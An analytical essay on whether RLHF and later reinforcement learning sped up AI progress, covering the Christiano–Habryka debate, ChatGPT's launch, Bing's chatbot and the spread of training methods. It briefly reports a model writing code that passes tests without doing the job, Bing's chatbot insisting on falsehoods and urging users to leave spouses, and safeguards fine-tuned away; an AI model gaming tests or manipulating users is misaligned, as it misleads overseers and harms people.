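In RLHF, however, someone has to pay for every comparison, whereas a checking program lets developers reward as many answers as their computers can generate, as long as they have suitable problems. Developers also avoid the errors of a reward model that has only learned to imitate human choices. A model can still earn rewards it shouldn't, for example by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. The method also works only where a program can check whether an answer is good, which excludes most of what InstructGPT's customers wanted.

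### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. The reweighting rule suggests that it can't, because the rule multiplies each answer's starting probability by some factor, so an answer that starts at zero stays at zero.

This limit means little for long answers. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million tries. If training raises its success at each step to 95%, it will do so 36% of the time. The model arguably had the ability before training, since a few million tries would probably have produced a correct proof, but nobody could have used it. The rule also describes an ideal in which training adjusts the probability of each answer separately. Real training changes one network that produces all the answers, so practice on some problems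 affects how the model handles others.

A natural test is to let the pretrained model answer a problem many times and see whether it is ever right. If it is, training may only have made correct answers more frequent. The test is less informative when the answers are short. If the solution is a whole number between 0 and 999, a thousand random guesses will include it 63% of the time, so researchers also have to check whether the model's reasoning is sound.

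There is better evidence on how much models improve after pretraining than on whether the improvement is new. Some of it is in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan discusses pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text at the end of pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes later and does not affect this number, so if two models have the same pretraining loss but different abilities, the difference must come largely from what happened after pretraining.

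Three versions of Anthropic's Claude fit this description. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that Anthropic computes from a range of capability tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's post, also lists figures for four OpenAI models, including two reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

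| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. Its o3 model scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, so GPT-4.5's drop from 0.904 to 0.876 was worth about 15 months of progress.

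Part of o3's advantage comes from the time it spends on each question. Extra computing when a model is used can raise its score without any further training. If a program can check the answers, a model that is right 20% of the time on each independent try will solve 89% of problems within ten tries. A reasoning model does something similar within one long answer, by trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. Reinforcement learning trains it to use the extra time well, so the effect of training is hard to separate from the effect of time. Separating them would require comparing models before and after training, with the same amount of time for both. The index figures do not allow this comparison, and Radar Digital notes that they come from tests run under different settings.

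Industry-wide trends also suggest that reinforcement learning raises capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when laboratories turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The dates match only loosely, since OpenAI did not release its first reasoning model until that September. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to reasoning models.

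In a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist looked at the companies separately and pointed out that the 2024 speedup was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. Two companies speeding up at different times would be better evidence for that explanation than one industry-wide trend. But the data are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's jump to the AI coding agents that now help its researchers.

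### How much of this belongs to human feedback?

Reinforcement learning is only one part of recent progress. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than before. This improvement came before any reinforcement learning on those models.

Kaplan says that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods rather than more computing, has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that were the most capable of their time. That limit is only about 300 times the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations used for GPT-3. backslashN (2026) says in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that it covers most of the models and the largest may have used more. *My picture of the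 present in AI* guesses that algorithmic progress accounts for 60% or 80% of AI progress.

RLHF accounts for only part of that 60% or 80%, because algorithmic progress also includes better network designs, better pretraining data, more efficient ways to run training, and other post-training methods. Among those methods, RL with verifiable rewards probably accounts for much of the recent gain in mathematics and coding, and only part of its success comes from work on human feedback.

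RLHF research contributed mostly engineering to later training with automatic rewards. When OpenAI's researchers first applied RLHF to language models, in a project they finished in 2019, they had to build a lot of infrastructure for running reinforcement learning on such models. They and their successors also showed that penalizing a model for drifting too far from its original behavior could keep the training under control. Anyone who later replaced the reward model with a program that checks answers could build on this work. The idea of an automatic reward is much older, however. Researchers had long used such rewards to train AI systems to play games, and RLHF departed from that tradition by using human feedback.

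Newer RLHF research contributes less to capabilities, though the effect can vary greatly from paper to paper. A better way to choose which answers people compare doesn't help when a program provides the reward, and neither does a finding about how raters' preferences lead to sycophancy. But an improvement to the training algorithm, such as the fix that kept Asghari and colleagues' training from collapsing, might help there too.

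Christiano's wild guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He has an obvious interest in a low estimate, and nobody can check it. But the estimate also covers his language model work, and he thinks an effect of this size still puts him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years. A typical later paper on RLHF presumably sped up AI much less.

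### Cheaper feedback for products

When ordinary contractors can judge the answers, a method that needs fewer comparisons saves a product team little compared with the cost of developing a leading model. The team could instead spend the same amount on comparisons and use the more efficient method to get the benefit of ten times as many, but by Aouad and colleagues' formula, going from 20,000 comparisons to 200,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 11%.

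More efficient use of labels could change what a company does when those labels require expert judgement. At the $300 per label assumed earlier, 200,000 comparisons by doctors or lawyers would cost $60 million, and 20,000 would cost $6 million. Many companies that would refuse to spend $60 million might spend $6 million, and would then train models for work they had previously left alone. RL with verifiable rewards cannot easily replace these experts, because no program can check whether medical or legal advice is good.

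Sample efficiency is valuable for safety because these same labels are expensive, so it is hard to get the benefit without the side effect. Christiano accepts that RLHF makes AI systems more useful, but argues that it doesn't seem to increase the abilities most directly relevant to risk, and that it affects dangerous capabilities indirectly, through that usefulness. His argument is plausible for a model that has become better at explaining a diagnosis, but less reassuring for one that has learned from experts to carry out long projects on its own, since that ability would also be useful in a takeover.

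### A reason to train larger models

RLHF also gave some safety researchers a reason to want larger language models. In mid-2017 Christiano and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, tried the method on a language model with a design older than the transformer, which today's chatbots use. The prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. RLHF can reinforce good answers only if the model sometimes produces them and the reward model can score them accurately, and both are difficult for a weak model.

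Several founders of Anthropic worked at OpenAI in those years, and they have since said that they scaled up language models partly to apply RLHF to them. This is good evidence that RLHF was a motive for scaling, though not the only one. Larger models also predicted text better and could do more tasks, which would have interested OpenAI even without any plans for human feedback.

Even if RLHF was only a minor motive for training larger models, its effect on capabilities could be large, because pretraining provides most of the knowledge and skill that RLHF draws out. A project that brings forward a much larger model by a month may raise capabilities more than years of improvements in using human ratings. Christiano therefore thinks the stronger charge against safety researchers is that they helped train large language models, not that they worked on RLHF itself.

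Keeping RLHF results private would have done little to weaken this motive, because the people who wanted larger models to try RLHF on worked at the laboratory that could build them and already knew the results.

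## Did RLHF bring money and competitors into AI?

Research can speed up AI without improving any model, if it persuades people to spend more on AI. Shlegeris advises researchers not to promote RLHF results heavily to raise funds, but his wording refers to a group raising money for its own projects. A visible success can also draw capital and rivals into AI as a whole. Shlegeris takes up this wider effect elsewhere in the post, where he asks whether RLHF had already done massive harm by making AI easier to commercialise.

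If a charitable foundation gives a safety group $2 million, the world's spending on AI hardly changes, and the foundation might otherwise have given the money to other safety researchers. But an investor who puts in $200 million wants a return, so the group has to build something it can sell. The demonstration that convinced the investor also shows other companies what is possible, and they may raise money to match it. A group's fundraising can therefore bring money and competitors into the whole field, mostly through demonstrations and products.

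Almost everyone in the debate uses ChatGPT as the example, but its developers did not expect much from it. According to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), they saw chatbots as a backwater and the launch as risky. Facebook had just withdrawn its own bot, Galactica, after it generated false research. If ChatGPT did bring billions of dollars into AI, a rule against promoting results to raise funds might not have prevented that investment.

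### Habryka's $10 billion

In early 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued with Paul Christiano in the comments under Christiano's defence of his RLHF work. Christiano had written that RLHF was not yet very important to AI companies' bottom line. Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT's release. He guessed that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation, and that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, because he saw no other substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

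Christiano saw other differences between ChatGPT and earlier models. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to the public, whereas it had offered earlier models mainly to software developers. ChatGPT was free and easy to use. Its underlying model was also much better than the original GPT-3, and most people had not noticed the progress in between. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations.

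Habryka doubted this. He thought it would be painful to produce enough good example conversations, and that imitation would give developers less control over what a chatbot says. He believed the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been their offensive or controversial answers, while Christiano thought it was that their underlying models were far weaker.

They also disagreed about what would have happened without ChatGPT. Christiano said it had such an impact because people's beliefs about language models lagged far behind what the models could do. He thought that gap would have closed eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4, so he preferred to ask how much money ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. techyes adds that OpenAI was already developing GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT, and that some staff wanted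 to wait and launch with the stronger model. If Christiano is right, much of the $10 billion might have arrived a few months later anyway.

### From dollars to weeks

Christiano asked Habryka how much he thought the world would invest in AI in 2023. Habryka guessed $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside organisations such as Google and Microsoft. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that total. Christiano had assumed a much narrower definition of AI investment, and after seeing Habryka's estimate he said he was probably happy to agree with the $10 billion figure.

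He guessed that a 2–5% increase in total investment might bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the increase lasted only one year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, so each dollar would speed it up three to five times as much. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, which accounts for much of the difference between their estimates. Habryka also factored in a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies, and he expected the extra investment to attract still more.

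If RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, Habryka's figures imply that it brought AGI four to eight weeks closer. Christiano's imply two weeks at most, and less if imitation would have worked nearly as well. These numbers are guesses, and neither man built a model to support his. They also concern the whole launch of ChatGPT, the most successful AI product of its time, which drew on years of RLHF work, rather than any single paper.

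In February 2023 the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January, two months after its launch, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. Habryka had not expected such extreme growth and raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50%, which would make it about $15 billion, or 3–7.5% of his totals.

Another commenter thought the totals were too high. If each of four large technology companies invested $50 billion and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would need about 55,000 people working on AI. These companies employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people each. A lower total would make ChatGPT's share larger. Its $10 billion would be almost 7% of $150 billion, for example.

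### How much credit is there to share?

Before the two of them agreed on a definition of investment, Christiano had argued that crediting one product with $10 billion of investment was too much. He said that GPT-3, GPT-4, the existence of OpenAI, decisions at Google and better chips had also affected investment, and that if each received credit on this scale, the total would be many times larger than the actual variation in investment.

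Habryka tried to show that his number was plausible. He guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and that half of this variation depends on which products succeed. With his totals, that half comes to between $50 billion and $125 billion, so ChatGPT would have to account for between 8% and 20% of it for his number to be right.

Christiano then pointed out a mistake in the way both of them had been adding, and the correction helped Habryka. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation, σ, is its square root. When causes are independent of one another, their variances add up:

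σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²

The variances of independent causes add up, but the sizes of their effects do not, because the causes often partly cancel out. Two independent causes that each typically move AI investment up or down by $10 billion will together typically move it by about $14 billion, since √(10² + 10²) is about 14. Suppose the standard deviation of AI investment is $100 billion, so its variance is 100², or 10,000. Each $10 billion cause has a variance of 10², or 100, so investment could have up to a hundred such causes. If effect sizes added up, it could have only ten.

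Habryka agreed that he had been thinking about the mathematics a bit wrong. Under the corrected rule, a $10 billion effect accounts for between 0.6% and 4% of the variance that products cause, which leaves plenty for the other causes on Christiano's list. The rule is only approximate here because the causes were not independent. For example, GPT-4 received much of its attention because ChatGPT had already made OpenAI famous. The correction removes an objection to the $10 billion figure but provides no evidence that the figure is right.

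### What two OpenAI models can tell us

The ideal test of how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success would compare two chatbots that differed only in whether they were trained with it. The closest available pair in early 2023 was OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. A Chinese version of OpenAI's documentation, hosted by dao-ai, describes text-davinci-002 as similar in capability to text-davinci-003 but trained with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. Christiano thought text-davinci-003 was only modestly better, based on direct comparisons he had seen.

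Some users had a different impression. One commenter had used text-davinci-002 for small Turing tests, in which people try to tell a machine from a person, and was unimpressed. He tried ChatGPT on the day of its release and quickly found it much better at dialogue. Another thought the main improvement was that ChatGPT kept track of longer conversations. A third attributed this to a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, which has nothing to do with RLHF.

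The comparison has two further weaknesses. OpenAI said that models trained by the same method might have learned from different data, so these two may differ in more than their training method. Human feedback also shaped both models, since text-davinci-002 had learned from answers that people rated highly. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about whether reinforcement learning beats imitating highly rated answers, but little about what a chatbot would be like without any human feedback.

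Average quality may also be the wrong measure of RLHF's commercial value. A commenter suggested that RLHF makes good answers only slightly better but bad ones much rarer, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely on how well they can prevent bad answers. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, similarly argued that tests on ordinary questions reveal little about how a model will behave when thousands of people are trying to make it misbehave. Such failures can lead to a product's withdrawal, as happened with Galactica. On this view, two models could have nearly equal test scores but very different commercial value.

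In MIT Technology Review's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (March 2023), ChatGPT developer Liam Fedus said that OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT from the same language model as InstructGPT, presumably a later version than the one in the 2022 paper, and by a similar method. OpenAI had added some conversational data, which helped a lot. John Schulman, another developer, said that the two models did not differ substantially in technical capability on standard benchmarks, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable.

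Their account weakens part of each side's case. Habryka's claim that RLHF was the only substantial difference from GPT-3 is wrong, since the conversational data and the better underlying model also mattered. But the better model cannot explain why ChatGPT became so much more popular than text-davinci-002, which belonged to the same GPT-3.5 generation and had been available for months. (Outsiders learned that text-davinci-002 was based on something newer than GPT-3 only when OpenAI published an index of its models, which supports Christiano's claim that people had missed the progress.) The remaining explanations are RLHF, the conversational data and the free chat window, and OpenAI introduced all three to the public within a few days. It released text-davinci-003, an RLHF model without the chat window, just before ChatGPT, so there was no time to see how much excitement that model would cause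 on its own.

Outsiders can no longer repeat the comparison. OpenAI withdrew both models on 4 January 2024.

### Microsoft's unruly chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insisted on false information or urged users to leave their spouses in some early conversations. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had trained it to imitate sample conversations, without RLHF. Habryka considered the release a natural experiment. If Gwern was right, he argued, Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF, and the result was not commercially viable.

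Gwern based his guess on several clues. The chatbot often repeated itself, as models do when they have only learned to predict text. Microsoft had little time to copy OpenAI's RLHF process after ChatGPT became a success. A Microsoft manager described the company's safety work at length and mentioned fine-tuning and filters, but not reinforcement learning. Gwern also guessed correctly that the chatbot used an early version of GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported in March that Microsoft had confirmed this.

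The evidence about RLHF is weaker. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching the chatbot without more training, because it would take time to reduce inaccurate or bizarre responses. Gwern took this as proof that Microsoft had skipped RLHF. The report fits his theory well, but the Journal did not specify what kind of training was missing.

Even if Gwern is right, Bing was a poor test of imitation. Christiano thought Microsoft had trained it badly. He noted that it repeated itself far more than text-davinci-002 or an early version of Google's LaMDA, neither of which had gone through reinforcement learning. Habryka was sceptical but conceded that poor data was a plausible explanation. He offered to bet that the chatbot would still fail much worse than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with supervised training alone.

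Bing also differed from ChatGPT in ways unrelated to RLHF. Microsoft said at launch that Bing's model was more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search. The chatbot could read current web pages, including articles and posts about its own strange behaviour, and these could affect its answers. Mikhail Parakhin, who managed the project at Microsoft, said the model became confused in long conversations about who had said what. It then continued the pattern of the conversation, so an argument led to more argument. This fault alone could explain some of the most alarming exchanges.

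Microsoft's first remedy was to limit the length of conversations. By early March, Parakhin was describing a choice of modes that used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", so Microsoft was using RLHF by then. This gives some support to Habryka's prediction that Microsoft would need it, but Parakhin did not say when Microsoft had started to use it or how much it helped.

The claim that the early chatbot was not commercially viable is harder to defend. Microsoft kept it running, and Fortune noted that it had caught the public's attention despite its glitches. A company with a small share of the search market may tolerate embarrassing answers that Google would not. If Gwern is right about the training, Microsoft entered the race with a chatbot that had little or no RLHF, which suggests that a lack of RLHF would not have kept Microsoft out.

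### Did ChatGPT start the race?

Habryka worried about competitors at least as much as about money. He considered Microsoft and Google less careful than the leading AI laboratories, and he thought regulation would be much harder once both companies were committed to AI. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot, and that a sudden series of AI breakthroughs might increase public support for regulation.

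Microsoft became interested in using GPT for search before ChatGPT launched. Windows Central's *Microsoft shares the secret sauce behind its Prometheus model*, which draws on an account by Jordi Ribas, who led search at Microsoft, reports that OpenAI showed the company a model significantly more powerful than GPT-3.5 in the summer of 2022. This led Microsoft to look for ways to build GPT into Bing. According to the Wall Street Journal, Microsoft was still working on this when OpenAI told it about the planned launch of ChatGPT, and some employees worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from Bing.

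Microsoft would therefore probably have challenged Google with a chatbot in 2023 even if ChatGPT had never appeared. ChatGPT probably made the challenge earlier and more urgent. Gwern thought it turned an ordinary project into a rush to launch before Google did. Google might also have responded more slowly if it had faced only a new Bing feature instead of the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

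### AI investment since 2022

Investment in AI increased greatly after ChatGPT, but not immediately. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI companies at about $96 billion in 2023, close to Habryka's guess for new companies and slightly less than in 2022. Within that total, investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose almost eightfold to $25.2 billion. Total corporate investment, which includes mergers and acquisitions, reached $252 billion in 2024.

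These figures leave out most of what large companies spend on their own data centres. Habryka thought ChatGPT had drawn Google into an arms race, and Google's parent, Alphabet, reports its capital spending every year.

| Year | Alphabet's capital spending |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $31.5 billion |
| 2023 | $32.3 billion |
| 2024 | $52.5 billion |
| 2025 | $91.4 billion |
| 2026 | $175–185 billion (company forecast in February 2026) |

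Alphabet's spending barely changed in the year after ChatGPT's launch. This supports the commenter who doubted that large companies could each invest $50 billion in AI in 2023, although the figures exclude most salaries. The spending then almost tripled in two years, and Alphabet expected it to nearly double again in 2026. ChatGPT may still have contributed to the increase, since companies need time to plan and build data centres. But by 2025 they also had much better models, more customers and AI agents that could write software, all of which were reasons to spend more.

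A rise in investment after ChatGPT therefore does not measure ChatGPT's effect, let alone RLHF's share of it. To take invented numbers, suppose that annual investment in some part of the industry grows from $100 billion to $300 billion in three years, and that it would have reached $280 billion without ChatGPT. ChatGPT's effect in the third year is then $20 billion, or a tenth of the rise. If RLHF deserves half the credit, its share is $10 billion, or a twentieth of the rise. Only the $100 billion and the $300 billion could be observed. The $280 billion is a guess about what would have happened without ChatGPT, and Habryka and Christiano could not agree on how much of the credit RLHF deserves.

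The growth since 2022 makes it more plausible that early investment attracts more, as Habryka assumes. It also makes a one-off $10 billion look small, since Alphabet alone expected to spend that much about every three weeks in 2026.

### Nielsen's case against alignment work

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) goes further than Habryka. He argues in *ASI existential risk* that most alignment work, however well-intentioned, brings dangerous AI closer. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at almost every intellectual task.

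Nielsen thinks the main danger is the power superintelligent systems would provide, whether or not people stay in control of them. Deep knowledge of biology can lead to both vaccines and engineered viruses. A company can train its model to refuse requests for a virus, but other people can remove the safeguards from existing models or build new ones that comply. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an openly available model to make it much more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. Making one company's AI obedient therefore does not make the world safe from superintelligence.

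Alignment work makes a company's AI easier to sell, and RLHF is Nielsen's main example. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, and RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the media to accept. ChatGPT's success then helped start a race towards superintelligence, backed by enormous amounts of money and talent. Nielsen expects each further improvement in alignment to make a more powerful generation of AI acceptable to the public.

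He calls alignment a form of "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it anyway. Markets provide much less of other kinds of safety, such as better institutions, defences against engineered viruses and ways to stop dangerous technologies from spreading, so he advises people who care about safety to work on those. He compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength, which is useful, but a swimmer who trains only their arms will eventually get worse at swimming.

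Nielsen accepts that alignment reduces some risks, including loss of control in the short term, and he does not say that nobody should work on it. He says he desperately hopes he is wrong about the rest. His history of ChatGPT relies on the claim that RLHF was crucial to its launch, which Christiano disputed. The two halves of his argument are also in tension. If companies can always find people to make their products behave, one researcher who leaves alignment slows the race very little. The argument works better as advice about where an extra person can do the most good than as evidence that each alignment researcher does much harm.

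Keeping the research private would not meet Nielsen's objection, because a company can sell a better product without publishing how it made it. His objection applies to doing the work for an AI company, whether or not it is published. He suggests that people ask whether their work makes those companies more powerful or builds strength elsewhere in society.

### Should critics object to the research or to the hype?

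Christiano had answered this kind of argument two years earlier. He thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by refusing to make it do what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax system so that taxes will hurt more and voters will resist new ones. That might help someone whose only aim is lower taxes, but it would probably make the remaining taxes more harmful.

He also thinks that safety research accounts for very little of the speed of AI progress. If a tenth of AI researchers worked on safety and ignored the side effects of their work on capabilities, he would expect them to speed up progress by less than 1%. Even if a field added 10% more people who were trying to advance capabilities, he thinks it might move only 3% faster, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power matters so much. His estimate for safety research is an average, so it can't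 settle Habryka's complaint that RLHF was exceptional because it removed an obstacle that had been keeping chatbots off the market.

Another researcher in the discussion was more worried than Christiano about safety work that improves general capabilities, but agreed with him about commercial value. He said safer systems are easier to sell, so even pure safety work might bring danger closer. He thought the effect was very small, and that worrying about it too much would rule out nearly everything. Public warnings about AI also draw attention to the field, including from investors.

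Christiano would rather critics object when a laboratory deliberately creates hype for its own advantage. He attributed much of the excitement about ChatGPT to the way OpenAI released it, open to everyone at the company's expense. He was not sure OpenAI had wanted hype, but he thought it clearly had not worried much about causing it. He contrasted this with Anthropic, which had trained a very similar chatbot long before and used it for research without attracting attention, even though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. Anthropic's restraint matches Shlegeris's advice about promotion almost exactly.

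The history of InstructGPT also suggests that excitement about a product does more to attract money and competitors than publishing the method behind it. OpenAI described its RLHF method in detail in early 2022, but the paper caused far less excitement than ChatGPT did that December. Investors and executives were reacting to a product they could try for themselves. If OpenAI had kept the paper private and launched the same chatbot, the public would hardly have noticed the difference, though competitors trying to build their own would have had less to work from.

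## Would others have found the same results, and does delay help?

Competitors who cannot read a paper may still find the same method themselves, hire someone who knows it, or copy what the finished model does. Secrecy delays them only until one of these happens. If rivals would have found a better way to train reward models within three months, keeping it private delays them by three months at most. It delays AI as a whole by much less, because one training method is a small part of what rivals are working on. Researchers use the word "replaceability" for the degree to which others would soon have produced the same result.

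### Was someone bound to develop RLHF?

Paul Christiano, whose team at OpenAI worked on RLHF before it mattered much commercially, says others would have developed it once it did. His main example is John Schulman, whose team he credits with building ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3's success, so Christiano expects that Schulman would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good. Christiano can imagine that nobody would have adopted RLHF, but mainly because cruder methods worked just as well, in which case avoiding RLHF would not have slowed anyone down.

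Oliver Habryka replied that the early teams included the same safety-minded people. He said that between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which he excluded because many of its staff came from OpenAI. (He put that period at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years, which helps his case.) Schulman cared about safety too, and Habryka guessed that Schulman would have dropped RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka said that RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano would be better evidence.

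DeepMind may have found the same results independently. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues described DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. They had trained it by reinforcement learning on human preferences, so Habryka's list was incomplete. But Geoffrey Irving, one of Sparrow's senior researchers, had started OpenAI's larger effort to apply RLHF to language models before he moved to DeepMind. Meta had weaker links to the early teams, and it used more than a million human comparisons to train Llama 2, which it released in July 2023. By then, however, anyone could read the InstructGPT paper and see how popular ChatGPT was. None of these cases shows that an unconnected team would have invented the method on its own.

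Habryka had also noticed that people defended RLHF work inconsistently, calling it valuable because it might not happen otherwise and harmless because others would do it anyway. Christiano's answer is that safety researchers gained by having RLHF early, when it had little commercial value, and that somebody else would have built it by the time it had a lot. This is consistent, but it works only if companies couldn't profit from the early start. If OpenAI's earlier RLHF work let it launch ChatGPT sooner, the head start helped the product as well as the research.

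Christiano's guess that his work from 2017 to 2020 brought powerful AI only a few days closer also depends on how soon others would have done the same work. The guess would be far too low if chatbots needed RLHF and nobody else would have built it for two years. He adds that even bringing forward a surge of interest in AI, like the one that followed ChatGPT, by a week would not have done major harm, because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risks of AI.

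### How long do technical leads last?

Reasoning models offer a later test with clearer dates. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. It said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason in writing, but it did not publish the method and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. The Chinese company DeepSeek demonstrated its own reasoning model 69 days later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's preview, it released DeepSeek-R1, which anyone could download, with a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems from a hard American school mathematics competition on a single try, against 79.2% for the finished version of o1.

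DeepSeek published the reinforcement learning algorithm that it later used for R1 in a mathematics paper in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI launched o1 in September, so part of what looks like catching up was parallel work. OpenAI's lead also began well before the launch. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had an internal project called Q*, which could solve some mathematics problems, and in July 2024 that the company had renamed it Strawberry. If o1 came out of that project, as press reports said, OpenAI was ahead for about 14 months, and outsiders could not use the result for nearly ten of them.

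The lead therefore lasted longer before the release than after it. Once rivals could try o1, they knew that the approach worked and roughly what it involved, so they could direct their computing power accordingly. A company that keeps its paper private but sells the product reveals this information.

Other recipes spread without being leaked. In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues published *Tülu 3*, a complete set of data, code and instructions for post-training, including RL with verifiable rewards. The models they trained from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 scored higher on the team's tests than Meta's own post-trained versions. Within about a week of R1's release, the company Hugging Face started a public project to rebuild the parts that DeepSeek had not released.

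Replication can also be slow. Stiennon and colleagues published their work on summaries in September 2020, along with their comparisons and some code. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, described the first open reproduction of how those results scale with model size. It came out three and a half years later, in March 2024, and listed more than 20 implementation details that someone repeating the work would have to get right. Several companies had trained models with RLHF in the meantime, so the delay applied to people without a commercial reason to hurry. A private finding about why reward models overfit might stay private for years in the same way. Secrecy seems to last longest for results that few competitors want, and those results probably also do the least to speed up AI.

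### Hiring and copying

Researchers take what they know with them when they change companies. California law makes most agreements not to work for a competitor unenforceable, and although trade secret law forbids people to take documents with them, they still remember which experiments failed. Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, then left for Thinking Machines, a new company, six months later. In 2025 Meta hired several OpenAI researchers, including people who had worked on o1. A new employee may save a team months with one sentence, such as "we tried that, and it collapses unless you do this first."

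Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, does not require knowing how the stronger model was trained. In an early example from March 2023, researchers at Stanford University distilled text-davinci-003, an RLHF model that OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. They paid OpenAI less than $500 for 52,000 examples written by the model and used them to fine-tune a small Meta model, calling the result Alpaca. In a blind comparison of the two models' answers, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times.

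*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed that such comparisons make the copies look better than they are. Imitation models picked up ChatGPT's confident style but closed little of the gap in factual accuracy, except on tasks that the copied examples covered well. Much of what RLHF adds is style and the ability to follow instructions, so it may be among the easiest things to copy.

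Reasoning turned out to be easier to copy than that paper might suggest. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples and trained smaller models to imitate them. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the competition problems. When DeepSeek trained the same starting model with large-scale reinforcement learning instead, that model solved 47%. For a company with a modest budget, copying a strong model's answers worked better than repeating the training that produced them.

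It is unclear how far Chinese companies rely on distillation. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its models, and Willison (2026) quotes a later call by Anthropic for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation is common, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. Both companies have a commercial interest in blaming copying, and their accusations do not show how much it helped. Even if it helped only a little, a laboratory that keeps its RLHF methods private loses some of their benefit to rivals whenever it sells access to the model.

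### Will AI systems rediscover results faster?

If AI systems can do the research, a rival may need less time to find a result on its own. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an interview in which Christiano worries that AI companies are increasingly automating AI development, and that this will rapidly improve and multiply the labour that goes into it.

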